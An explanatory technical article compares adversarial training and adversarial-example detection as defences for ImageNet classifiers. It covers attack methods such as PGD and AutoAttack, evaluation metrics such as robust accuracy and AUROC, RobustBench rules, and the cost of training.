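# Detection and adversarial training as defences for ImageNet classifiers: how to compare them and what the evidence shows

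## Adversarial images, ImageNet classifiers and two kinds of defence

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. The best ones are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) are learned from labelled photographs. They do well on ordinary photographs but very badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. The change can be so small that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference.

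Researchers have mostly tried two defences. Adversarial training, also called robust training, trains the classifier on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. Detection adds a test that flags or refuses inputs that appear adversarial. The two are hard to compare because they have different goals and because either looks effective against a weak attack.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for very small changes that would make AlexNet, a famous early ImageNet network, misclassify photographs it had classified correctly, and they found one for every photograph they tried. In the examples they print, AlexNet labels every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness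 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, the same researchers added noise so heavy that the digits became hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. More than a decade later, theorists are still working on why. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts with two pictures that look identical, only one of which the network classifies as a panda.

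### The attacker's problem

Here x is the image as a long list of numbers, y is its correct label, θ is the classifier's weights and δ is the change to the image. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, L(θ, x, y). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

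The attacker holds the weights still and changes the picture to push the loss up:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the budget, the largest change allowed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its account of both attack and defence on this maximisation. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier picked a wrong label instead and looked for the smallest change that produces it. A fixed budget is better for comparing defences because the same limit on the size of the change applies to each one.

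The attacker wants to cause an error but uses the loss as a proxy. *RobustBench*, a 2021 paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that set up a public ranking of defended classifiers, counts a change as successful if it stays within the allowed set and the class with the highest score is no longer y. This outcome is yes or no, so it gives a search no gradient to follow. The loss usually varies smoothly, so the attacker tries to increase it instead.

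Most work measures the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, √(Σ δᵢ²).

An ℓ∞ budget limits how far an attacker can change each colour value in an image. A digital photograph normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 4/255 therefore lets the attacker move each number by at most four steps in either direction, about 1.6% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attacker may choose the change separately for every colour of every pixel.

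An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's numbers, so a larger change to one number leaves less for the others. Croce and colleagues allow 0.5 for colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, each of which holds 3,072 numbers. An attacker who uses the whole budget on one number can move it by half its range, about 127 steps. Spread evenly, the same budget moves every number by a little over two steps.

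Both norms exclude many changes that would not mislead a person. A small rotation, a shift in colour or a sticker on the object can far exceed either budget and still leave it obvious what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The norms are useful because everyone can apply them in the same way, with budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same.

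### One gradient step, then many

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a single linear unit to explain why a change as small as four steps out of 255 can have an effect. The unit multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, giving w·x. Adding a change δ to the input makes the output w·x + w·δ. If an attacker sets every δᵢ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of its weight, no terms in w·δ cancel, and the output grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

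n grows with the size of the picture, while the budget ε stays the same. A 224 × 224 colour picture holds 150,528 numbers, so at 4/255 the output can move by about 2,360 times the average weight, compared with about 48 times for a 32 × 32 picture. These figures assume the same average weight at both sizes, which training need not produce, and deep networks are only roughly linear. Random noise matches the signs of the weights only about half the time, so most of its effect cancels, which fits the result with the digits.

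In a deep network the gradient does the job of the weights. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues then take a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel value by the full ℓ∞ budget, in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were linear, no other change within the budget would increase it more. With a budget of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, one such step changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network.

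The loss is not a straight line, though, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and looks again after each:

1. Start from the original picture or, better, from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the current picture through the classifier and compute the loss against the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every number in the picture.
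4. Move every number by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Pull back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1.
6. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds. Then, if there is time, start again from another random point.

Step 5 is the projection. In the example above, it moves a red value that began at 120 and has reached 125 back to 124. The method is called "descent" because it minimises the negative of the loss, which is the same as maximising the loss.

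Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst picture within the budget, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each of several pictures, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD.

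As they acknowledge, this evidence is not a proof, because every run could have missed an isolated and much worse point. Finding an exact answer is impractical because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, but an attack may fail only because the attacker took too few steps or chose a bad step size.

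### What the attacker can see

Everything above assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. This is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send images to the model and read its answers.

Black-box attackers still have two good options. They can query the classifier repeatedly, changing the picture a little each time and keeping the change if confidence in the right label drops. Or they can attack a different model and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) also describes a grey-box attacker, who has the training data but not the architecture. This attacker trains a substitute model on that data and runs a gradient attack on the substitute.

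Adversarial images made for one network fool other networks more often than one might expect, but the rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for each of six networks and tested them on the other five. Depending on the pair, the second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of them.

Croce and colleagues rank classifiers by white-box standards, which assume that the attacker knows the model fully. This is the natural choice for a claim of robustness because an attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. A defence that works only while its weights stay secret has a much narrower claim. Adding a detector raises a second question, which is whether the attacker knows only the classifier or the detector as well.

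### ImageNet and ResNet-50

The classifiers discussed here are trained on the subset of ImageNet used in an annual competition from 2012 on. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that this subset has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers checked the labels by vote. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Researchers generally use the validation images as their test set.

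Some of the classes are very close together. The list includes 120 breeds of dog, and each picture has exactly one correct label.

ResNet-50 is the standard classifier for this dataset. Deep networks had been hard to train, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) addressed this by adding a shortcut around each block of layers. The block computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its input x, so the output is F(x) + x. If no correction is useful, F(x) can be zero and the input passes through unchanged. The network is named for its 50 layers with weights: an initial convolution, 48 more in sixteen blocks of three, and a final layer with one output per class. The usual input is a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, and processing one image takes 3.8 billion multiplications and additions.

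In the original paper, ResNet-50's first guess was wrong for 22.85% of the validation images, an accuracy of about 77%, with its predictions averaged over ten crops of each image. A standard, undefended ResNet-50 has a similar accuracy, 76.52%, on a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images. Evaluators use this sample because running strong attacks on all 50,000 would take too long.

When an attacker can change the image by up to 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the 76.52% accuracy falls to 0.0%. This result comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the first two of which are versions of PGD.

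### A right answer or an alarm

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a panda so that an ordinary classifier labels it as something else. A robustly trained classifier, if it works, still labels it "panda", while a working detector flags the image as an attack without identifying what it shows. Aldahdooh and colleagues make the same distinction between methods that try to classify the attacked image correctly and methods that try to detect and reject it before the classifier acts on it.

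A detector's usefulness depends on what the system can do after it flags an image. A website that checks uploaded photographs can reject a flagged one or send it to a human moderator with little disruption. A self-driving car must still choose how to act when its detector flags a camera image.

The attacker's task also differs between the two defences. Against a robustly trained classifier, the attacker needs a change within the budget that produces a wrong label. Against an ordinary classifier with a detector, the change must also go undetected. Much of the appeal of detection is that this task seems harder and that the defender does not have to label the attacked picture correctly. But a detector is also a calculation on the picture, so an attacker who knows it can search for changes that satisfy both conditions at once. The main dispute about detectors is whether the second condition makes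 the attack much harder.

Either defence can also do harm when there is no attack. Adversarial training changes the classifier, which may make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. A detector can leave the classifier unchanged but still reject unaltered images.

### Why small pictures are a different test

Much of the research on both defences uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all 32 × 32 pixels. An ImageNet image at the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels contains 49 times as many numbers, all of which the attacker may change. ImageNet also has 999 wrong labels for each image, compared with nine in CIFAR-10, and many are similar to the right one. An attack that gets one breed of terrier classified as another counts as a success just as much as one that gets a dog classified as a lorry.

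Adversarial training on ImageNet also takes a lot of compute. One forward pass over the training set with ResNet-50 takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications and additions, and training needs backward passes as well. Adversarial training also attacks the training images, and each step of the attack needs its own forward and backward pass. With a ten-step attack, it takes roughly eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has one twenty-sixth as many images, and they are far smaller, so a university group can try another idea when one fails.

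Researchers often test defences on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. In 2021 the ℓ∞ rankings in RobustBench, a benchmark maintained by Croce and colleagues, had 63 entries for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. Researchers most commonly report RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). That budget is twice the 4/255 RobustBench allows on ImageNet. Detection researchers also tend to use datasets other than ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, but not on full-size ImageNet.

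## Setting the attack budget and choosing the measure

Papers on robust training usually report robust accuracy, and papers on detection usually report AUROC. These measure different things, and a reader can't convert one into the other without more information. If a robustly trained ResNet-50 scores 35% and a detector scores 0.98, those figures alone don't show that detection is the better defence.

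### A worst case and an average

Robust accuracy is a worst case over all the changes an attacker may make to an image. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x. Then:

robust accuracy = share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An image counts as a failure if even one permitted change defeats the defence. The permitted changes include no change at all (δ = 0), so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

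Evaluators estimate robust accuracy by running attacks and counting the images on which every attack fails. Croce and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound, since an attack that wasn't tried might succeed. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, and RobustBench does not use it.

AUROC is an average over pairs of images. The detector gives every image a suspicion score s. For a random attacked image x′ and a random clean image x:

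AUROC = P(s(x′) > s(x)) + ½ P(s(x′) = s(x))

A detector's AUROC is 0.5 if its scores are random and 1 if it ranks every attacked image above every clean one. The attacked images come only from the attacks the researchers chose to run. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for example, tests a detector on ImageNet and two small-image datasets against five attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. A high score against all five doesn't show how well the detector would handle a change that none of them produces, which is one reason the paper also tests an attacker who knows the detector.

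AUROC also leaves out the classifier. A detector could rank attacked images perfectly while the classifier beside it mislabels half of all clean photographs.

### How large a budget

RobustBench (Croce et al.) sets the ImageNet budget at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for every classifier, whatever its input size. One budget works for all sizes because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately. An ℓ2 budget would not carry over so easily, because doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixel values. The same ℓ2 budget, spread evenly, then changes each value only half as much.

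A budget can also be so large that the test is no longer meaningful. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) describes a detector for handwritten digits whose designers reported missing at most 5% of attacks, with up to 20% false alarms, at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker could often swap in a genuine picture of another digit, which no detector should flag, so the low miss rate suggests that the detector was tested against a weak attack.

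Comparing results across budgets can reveal a weak attack. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows. Reported figures sometimes rise. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) reports 99.2% for its detector, RADAR, at a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255, about three times as large, against the same type of attack. If the detector, threshold and test images were the same, the attack with the larger budget failed on some images that the smaller one had broken. The gap is tiny, but it would mean that the higher figure is not a true worst case.

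### What AutoAttack runs

Researchers who tune their own attacks can easily end up with a weak one and a flattering number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that there would be nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

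1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far.
2. APGD-DLR does the same search with a different loss. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels that the classifier scores highest on the original picture.
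3. FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the picture into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack is a black-box attack. It makes random changes and stops after 5,000 queries to the classifier.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail badly. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD no longer knows where to go. A defence can cause this without becoming any more robust. It only has to multiply the classifier's raw class scores z (the logits) by a large constant, which leaves every decision as it was. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, cancels the constant:

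DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the ratio. AutoAttack's targeted version puts the score of the chosen wrong class in the numerator and adjusts the denominator slightly.

Two of the classifiers that Croce and Hein tested show how much the choice of attack matters. The figures are the percentages of images still classified correctly, and each average is the arithmetic mean across the four attacks.

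| Classifier and budget | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | Average of the four | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustly trained ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 33.5 | 27.6 |
| A defended CIFAR-10 classifier, 8/255 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 31.3 | 0.00 |

The last column counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. By that standard, the CIFAR-10 classifier has no robustness. APGD-CE alone would have given it a robust accuracy of 89%, and the average over all four attacks is 31%. Croce and colleagues criticise DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for this kind of averaging.

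AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 classifiers, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein still recommend it only as the minimum test for a new defence. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which compares attacks by allowing each the same number of forward and backward passes and keeping the best change to the input found at any point in the run. A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the name of the attack and the compute it used.

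### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every classifier it ranks. Croce and colleagues have published the list of the 5,000 validation images it uses for ImageNet. They let each classifier resize and crop the images in its own way, treating this as a design choice like the architecture.

The results are easy to reproduce. Across four random seeds, the attack left ResNet-18, a small robust network, with a robust accuracy of 25.31% and a standard deviation of 0.01 points. Different software versions can shift clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points. Sample size matters more, because at a robust accuracy of 35%, testing on 5,000 images leaves a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. A lead of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better.

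RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence:

- Classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they round the input to a few coarse levels. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow.
- Classifiers with a random component. They may get the same picture right on one run and wrong on the next, which blurs the definition of robust accuracy, and the randomness also makes the gradients noisy.
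- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each picture before they answer. Computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive.

RobustBench excludes all these designs because they often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Evaluators need to build a special attack for each one to find out whether it improves robustness. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules could discourage research on the excluded designs, and they plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. That seems like the right trade-off for a ranking, but it means that a defence's absence from RobustBench is not evidence against it.

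RobustBench also requires new entries to have a public paper and their developers to share the trained weights, though the weights need not be public. It lists results without weights only provisionally and marks them as unverified. If an outside attack reduces a classifier's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the ranking shows the lower accuracy.

AutoAttack can fail even on classifiers that satisfy the rules. One warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than the white-box attacks, even though the white-box attacks have more information. The software therefore raises a flag when the black-box Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The flag was prompted by a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce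 and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Croce and colleagues include an undefended ResNet-50 in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, so *VanillaBench* (2026) is not quite right when it criticises RobustBench for listing only robust models. But most of the other architectures in the ranking have no undefended version, so a reader cannot see how much clean accuracy each defended model lost.

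### Why detectors have no such ranking

RobustBench requires a label for every picture, so a classifier cannot refuse to classify one. Adding a refusal option would be easy enough, but the attack is a harder problem.

AutoAttack is designed to fool the classifier without accounting for a detector, so it is a fixed attack when evaluators run it against a classifier with a detector attached. Researchers dispute whether its images are unusually easy to detect. A fair test has to attack the classifier and the detector together. Detectors work in so many different ways that evaluators generally have to design a new attack for each one. Croce and colleagues excluded some classifiers because of the same difficulty.

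Tramèr adds that detection has no long-standing baseline. Researchers are quick to suspect a claimed robust accuracy far above what adversarial training achieves, but they have no similar result to compare with a claim about a detector. Even the attack budgets differ among the ImageNet detection papers in his survey, which tested ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, 10/255 and 26/255.

### Thresholds and false alarms

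A detector's score only becomes useful once someone chooses a threshold t and flags every image that scores above it. Two rates then describe the detector:

true-positive rate = P(s(x′) > t), the share of attacked images that it flags

false-positive rate = P(s(x) > t), the share of clean images that it flags

The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is one minus the true-positive rate. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC therefore includes performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all clean images.

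This is how a detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor false-positive rate. Consider two invented detectors:

- The first is confused by unusual photographs. It scores 5% of clean images above every attacked image, and the remaining clean images below every attacked one.
- The second is blind to certain attacks. It scores 5% of attacked images below every clean image, and the remaining attacked images above every clean one.

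Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.95. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of clean images, the first catches no attacks and the second catches 95%.

A true-positive rate is of little use if the false-positive rate is very high. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* reports results at both 5% and 50% false positives. Against one adaptive attack with a budget of 0.01, the robust accuracy of Trapdoor, an older detector, is 0.2% at 5% false positives and 49.5% at 50%. For SID, another detector, it rises from 8.9% to 50.9%. Flagging images by coin toss would also catch half the attacked images and half the clean ones, so the higher figures are almost no evidence that the detectors work.

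### Robust accuracy with detection

A fair comparison needs a measure that covers the classifier and the detector together. Write ⊥ for a refusal, and let f now stand for the whole defence, which answers each picture with either a label or ⊥. Tramèr defines the error rate of such a defence, and one minus that error gives:

robust accuracy with detection = share of test images for which f(x) = y and, for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) is either y or ⊥

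The defence may refuse to label an attacked image, but it must label the clean one correctly, so refusing a clean image counts as an error. Without this condition, a defence that refused every image would score 100% without labelling any of them correctly, because an attacker could never make it give a wrong label.

Refusing a clean image that the classifier would have mislabelled does not add an error, since the image already counts as one. Refusing an attacked image never counts as an error, which overstates a detector's usefulness in a system that always needs an answer, such as a self-driving car.

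### Converting a detector's rates

Most detection papers do not report this measure. If they give both rates at one threshold, a reader can still work out a bound. An image can fail because the detector flags it when clean, because the classifier mislabels it when clean, or because some attacked version gets past the detector with a wrong label. Adding up the shares gives the formula that Tramèr uses:

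error with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error

The sign is ≤ because the sum counts an image twice if it fails in two ways.

A ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.13% has a clean error of 23.87%. If it is paired with a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, the total error is at most the sum of missed attacks, false positives and clean error, which is 5% + 5% + 23.87% = 33.87%. Robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 66.13%. It cannot exceed the clean accuracy, and it would be about 68.7% if the three kinds of failure were independent. Tramèr does the same calculation for a published CIFAR-10 detector with 5% clean error, 19% missed attacks and 20% false positives, and gets a robust accuracy of at least 56%. He considers this implausibly high given how well robust classifiers perform.

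The bound holds only if the 95% figure applies to every attack within the budget. The miss rate must therefore be the share of images for which at least one permitted change gets through, but detection papers usually measure it for one attack at a time. If two attacks each escape the detector on a different 5% of images, an attacker who tries both gets through on 10%, and one who tries ten such attacks could get through on half.

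An attack aimed at the detector can do far more damage. If it cuts the true-positive rate from 95% to 50%, the guaranteed robust accuracy falls from 66% to 21%. Below a true-positive rate of about 29%, the formula gives no guarantee. How far the 66% can be trusted therefore depends on the strongest attack used to test the detector, just as trust in a robust accuracy from AutoAttack depends on the strength of AutoAttack.

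Researchers also need to say which images they counted. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which sets its threshold at 5% false positives, scores its detector on 1,000 successful attacks in each evaluation. That is a reasonable way to test a detector, but it leaves out failed attacks. If an attack fools the classifier on 60% of images and the detector misses 10% of those, the attacker gets past both on 6% of all images, not 10%. The difference is small for an undefended ImageNet classifier, because nearly every attack succeeds, but it is large for a robust one.

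An AUROC on its own is not enough for this conversion. Tramèr left out detectors whose papers reported only an AUROC, because he could not derive a useful bound from it. A weak bound does follow from the geometry of the curve. For an AUROC of A, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to at most √(2(1 − A)) at some threshold. With A = 0.98, that sum is at most 20%, which gives the same ResNet-50 a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56% at that threshold. But the AUROC does not determine where the threshold is or how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms.

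### When attacks are rare

The conversion gives equal weight to false alarms and missed attacks, and it does not account for how often attacks happen. For someone who has to respond to the alarms, that frequency can matter most.

Suppose a website receives a million photographs and one in 10,000 is adversarial. The detector from the example above, with 95% true positives and 5% false positives, then produces:

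- 95 correct alarms, from 100 attacked images
- 49,995 false alarms, from 999,900 clean images

Only one alarm in about 530 is right. In general, if π is the share of images that someone has attacked:

share of alarms that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Catching every attack would barely help, since only one alarm in 501 would then be correct. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make about one alarm in twelve correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one clean image in 10,500. A test on 5,000 clean images is too small to establish such a rate, because a detector that achieved it would average about half a false alarm per test.

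The two invented detectors differ greatly by this standard. At thresholds just low enough to flag every attack that scores above the bulk of clean images, the detector that mistakes unusual photographs for attacks raises 500 false alarms for each correct one, while the detector that misses certain attacks raises no false alarms. Yet they have the same AUROC, and the conversion gives both the same bound with the ResNet-50, about 71%, so the two rates need to be reported separately.

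### What a usable report gives

AUROC can help researchers compare versions of a detector during development. For a comparison with robust training, a report needs these figures:

1. The dataset, the network, the norm and the budget ε, with the number of test images and how the researchers chose them.
2. The clean accuracy of the undefended classifier, and that of the whole defence with refused clean images counted as errors.
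3. The name, number of steps and number of restarts of every attack, and whether it targeted the detector as well as the classifier.
4. The false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test, and the number of clean images behind it.
5. The true-positive rate at that same threshold for each attack, and the share of all images on which at least one attack got through.
6. Robust accuracy with detection, under the strongest combination of attacks tried.
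7. For a detector meant for real use, the expected share of attacked images and the share of alarms that would then be right.

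## Training a robust ImageNet classifier, its gain and its cost

Under AutoAttack at 4/255, an undefended ResNet-50 gets no ImageNet photographs right. A standard adversarially trained ResNet-50 gets about 35% right, and the best large networks get 60% to 70%. Detectors should be judged against those figures. Adversarial training also cuts ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76% to 64%, and it protects much less well against kinds of change it did not include.

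### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small, on average, over the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, which the trainer solves approximately with a few steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues put the two halves together in this form. One training step goes in this order:

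1. Draw a batch of training photographs with their labels, and crop and flip them at random as in ordinary training.
2. Hold the weights still and run PGD on every photograph in the batch.
3. Run the attacked photographs through the network and compute the loss against the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked pictures as fixed, and move the weights a little way against it.
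5. Discard the attacked pictures and draw the next batch.

The attack has to start from scratch each time because the weights have changed. An image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones, so a set of attacked images prepared in advance would soon be outdated.

Step 4 treats the worst change δ as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the loss falls steadily anyway.

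Clean images can also have a place in the loss. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) write the common variants as one formula:

training loss = L(clean) + β × [L(attacked) − L(clean)]

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, setting it to 1 trains only on attacked images, and setting it to ½ gives clean and attacked images equal weight. TRADES, another widely used method, replaces the bracket with a penalty on how far the attack shifts the network's predicted probabilities, rather than on how wrong they are.

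The choice of β trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Wang, Mo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it against attacks at 8/255. Training on attacked images alone gave 84.3% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy. Weighting clean and attacked images equally raised clean accuracy by three points, to 87.3%, but lowered robust accuracy by about four points, to 40.1%.

### Choosing the recipe

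Every attack step adds to the compute, so trainers take as few as they can get away with. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, measured what each step buys on ImageNet. They used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is a network that cuts a picture into patches and compares the patches with one another. They trained it cheaply for 200 epochs (passes over the training set) and then fine-tuned it for 20 more at full resolution. They varied the number of attack steps in the fine-tuning and tested each result with 20-step PGD at 4/255:

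| Attack steps in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 50.6 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 52.5 |

The second step adds 1.7 points and the third almost nothing, so most ImageNet recipes use two or three steps, compared with about ten on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's smaller perturbation budget probably helps, because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance.

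Researchers usually train a network with the same budget they plan to test it with, so nearly all the ImageNet networks discussed here were trained at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The training schedule varies more. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a basic recipe in *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing robust networks. They train convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, with random crops and flips and a learning rate that drops tenfold after epoch 30 and again after epoch 60. They train transformers for 300 epochs with much heavier augmentation, which distorts, blends and partly covers the training pictures.

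Initialisation also affects robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein find that adversarial training produces more robust networks when it starts from a strong network already trained in the ordinary way. Starting this way also lets them use heavy augmentation, which earlier work had advised against but which they find helps, especially over long training schedules.

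These choices can matter as much as the architecture. Mao and colleagues trained a Swin-B, a transformer that compares patches within local windows, to a robust accuracy of 47.4% under AutoAttack. Another group's Swin-B, which Wang, Li and colleagues list among earlier results, reaches 56.2% at the same budget. Anyone claiming that a new architecture is more robust has to hold the training recipe fixed, because otherwise the comparison mostly measures how carefully each model was trained.

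### The one-step shortcut

A single-step attack is a version of the fast gradient sign method. Training with it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, compared with four times as much for three steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter made this practical for ImageNet in *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), starting the step from a random point within the budget.

A network can learn to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust. The attack tests a single point per image, one long step away in the direction of the first gradient, and it finds an adversarial example only if the loss keeps rising in that direction. Any weights that make the loss low at that point satisfy the training objective, including weights that curve the loss so that the first gradient leads to a harmless point while adversarial examples remain elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

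Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy on the one-step training images stays high or jumps, while accuracy under PGD can collapse to nearly zero, so the training figures alone don't reveal the failure. Running PGD with ten or more steps on a few hundred held-out images after every epoch detects it and takes little compute. If the accuracy collapses, the trainer can return to an earlier copy of the weights.

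Adversarial training can still rely mostly on one-step attacks if it ends with stronger ones. Wang, Li and colleagues pre-trained ViT-B/16 with one-step attacks and fine-tuned it with three-step attacks. It reached 52.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, the same as a network trained with three-step attacks throughout. A network trained with one-step attacks in both stages scored about two points lower but did not collapse.

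Free adversarial training, proposed by Shafahi and colleagues in 2019, saves compute in another way. A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the pixels. The method repeats each batch several times and uses both gradients each time to update the weights and the images together.

### What the training costs to run

Estimates of the total cost range widely. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a figure of 3 to 30 times the time needed for a non-robust network. They also give totals for the large networks in their comparison, apparently counting one forward pass for each attack step and one for the update. On that count:

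- ResNet-50, with three attack steps and 90 epochs, would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations (115 million images × 3.8 billion operations × 4 passes).
- Swin-L, a larger relative of Swin-B and the previous record holder in their comparison, needed 5.3 × 10¹⁹, about 30 times as much.
- ViT-g, their own largest network, needed 6.3 × 10²⁰, about 360 times as much as the ResNet-50.

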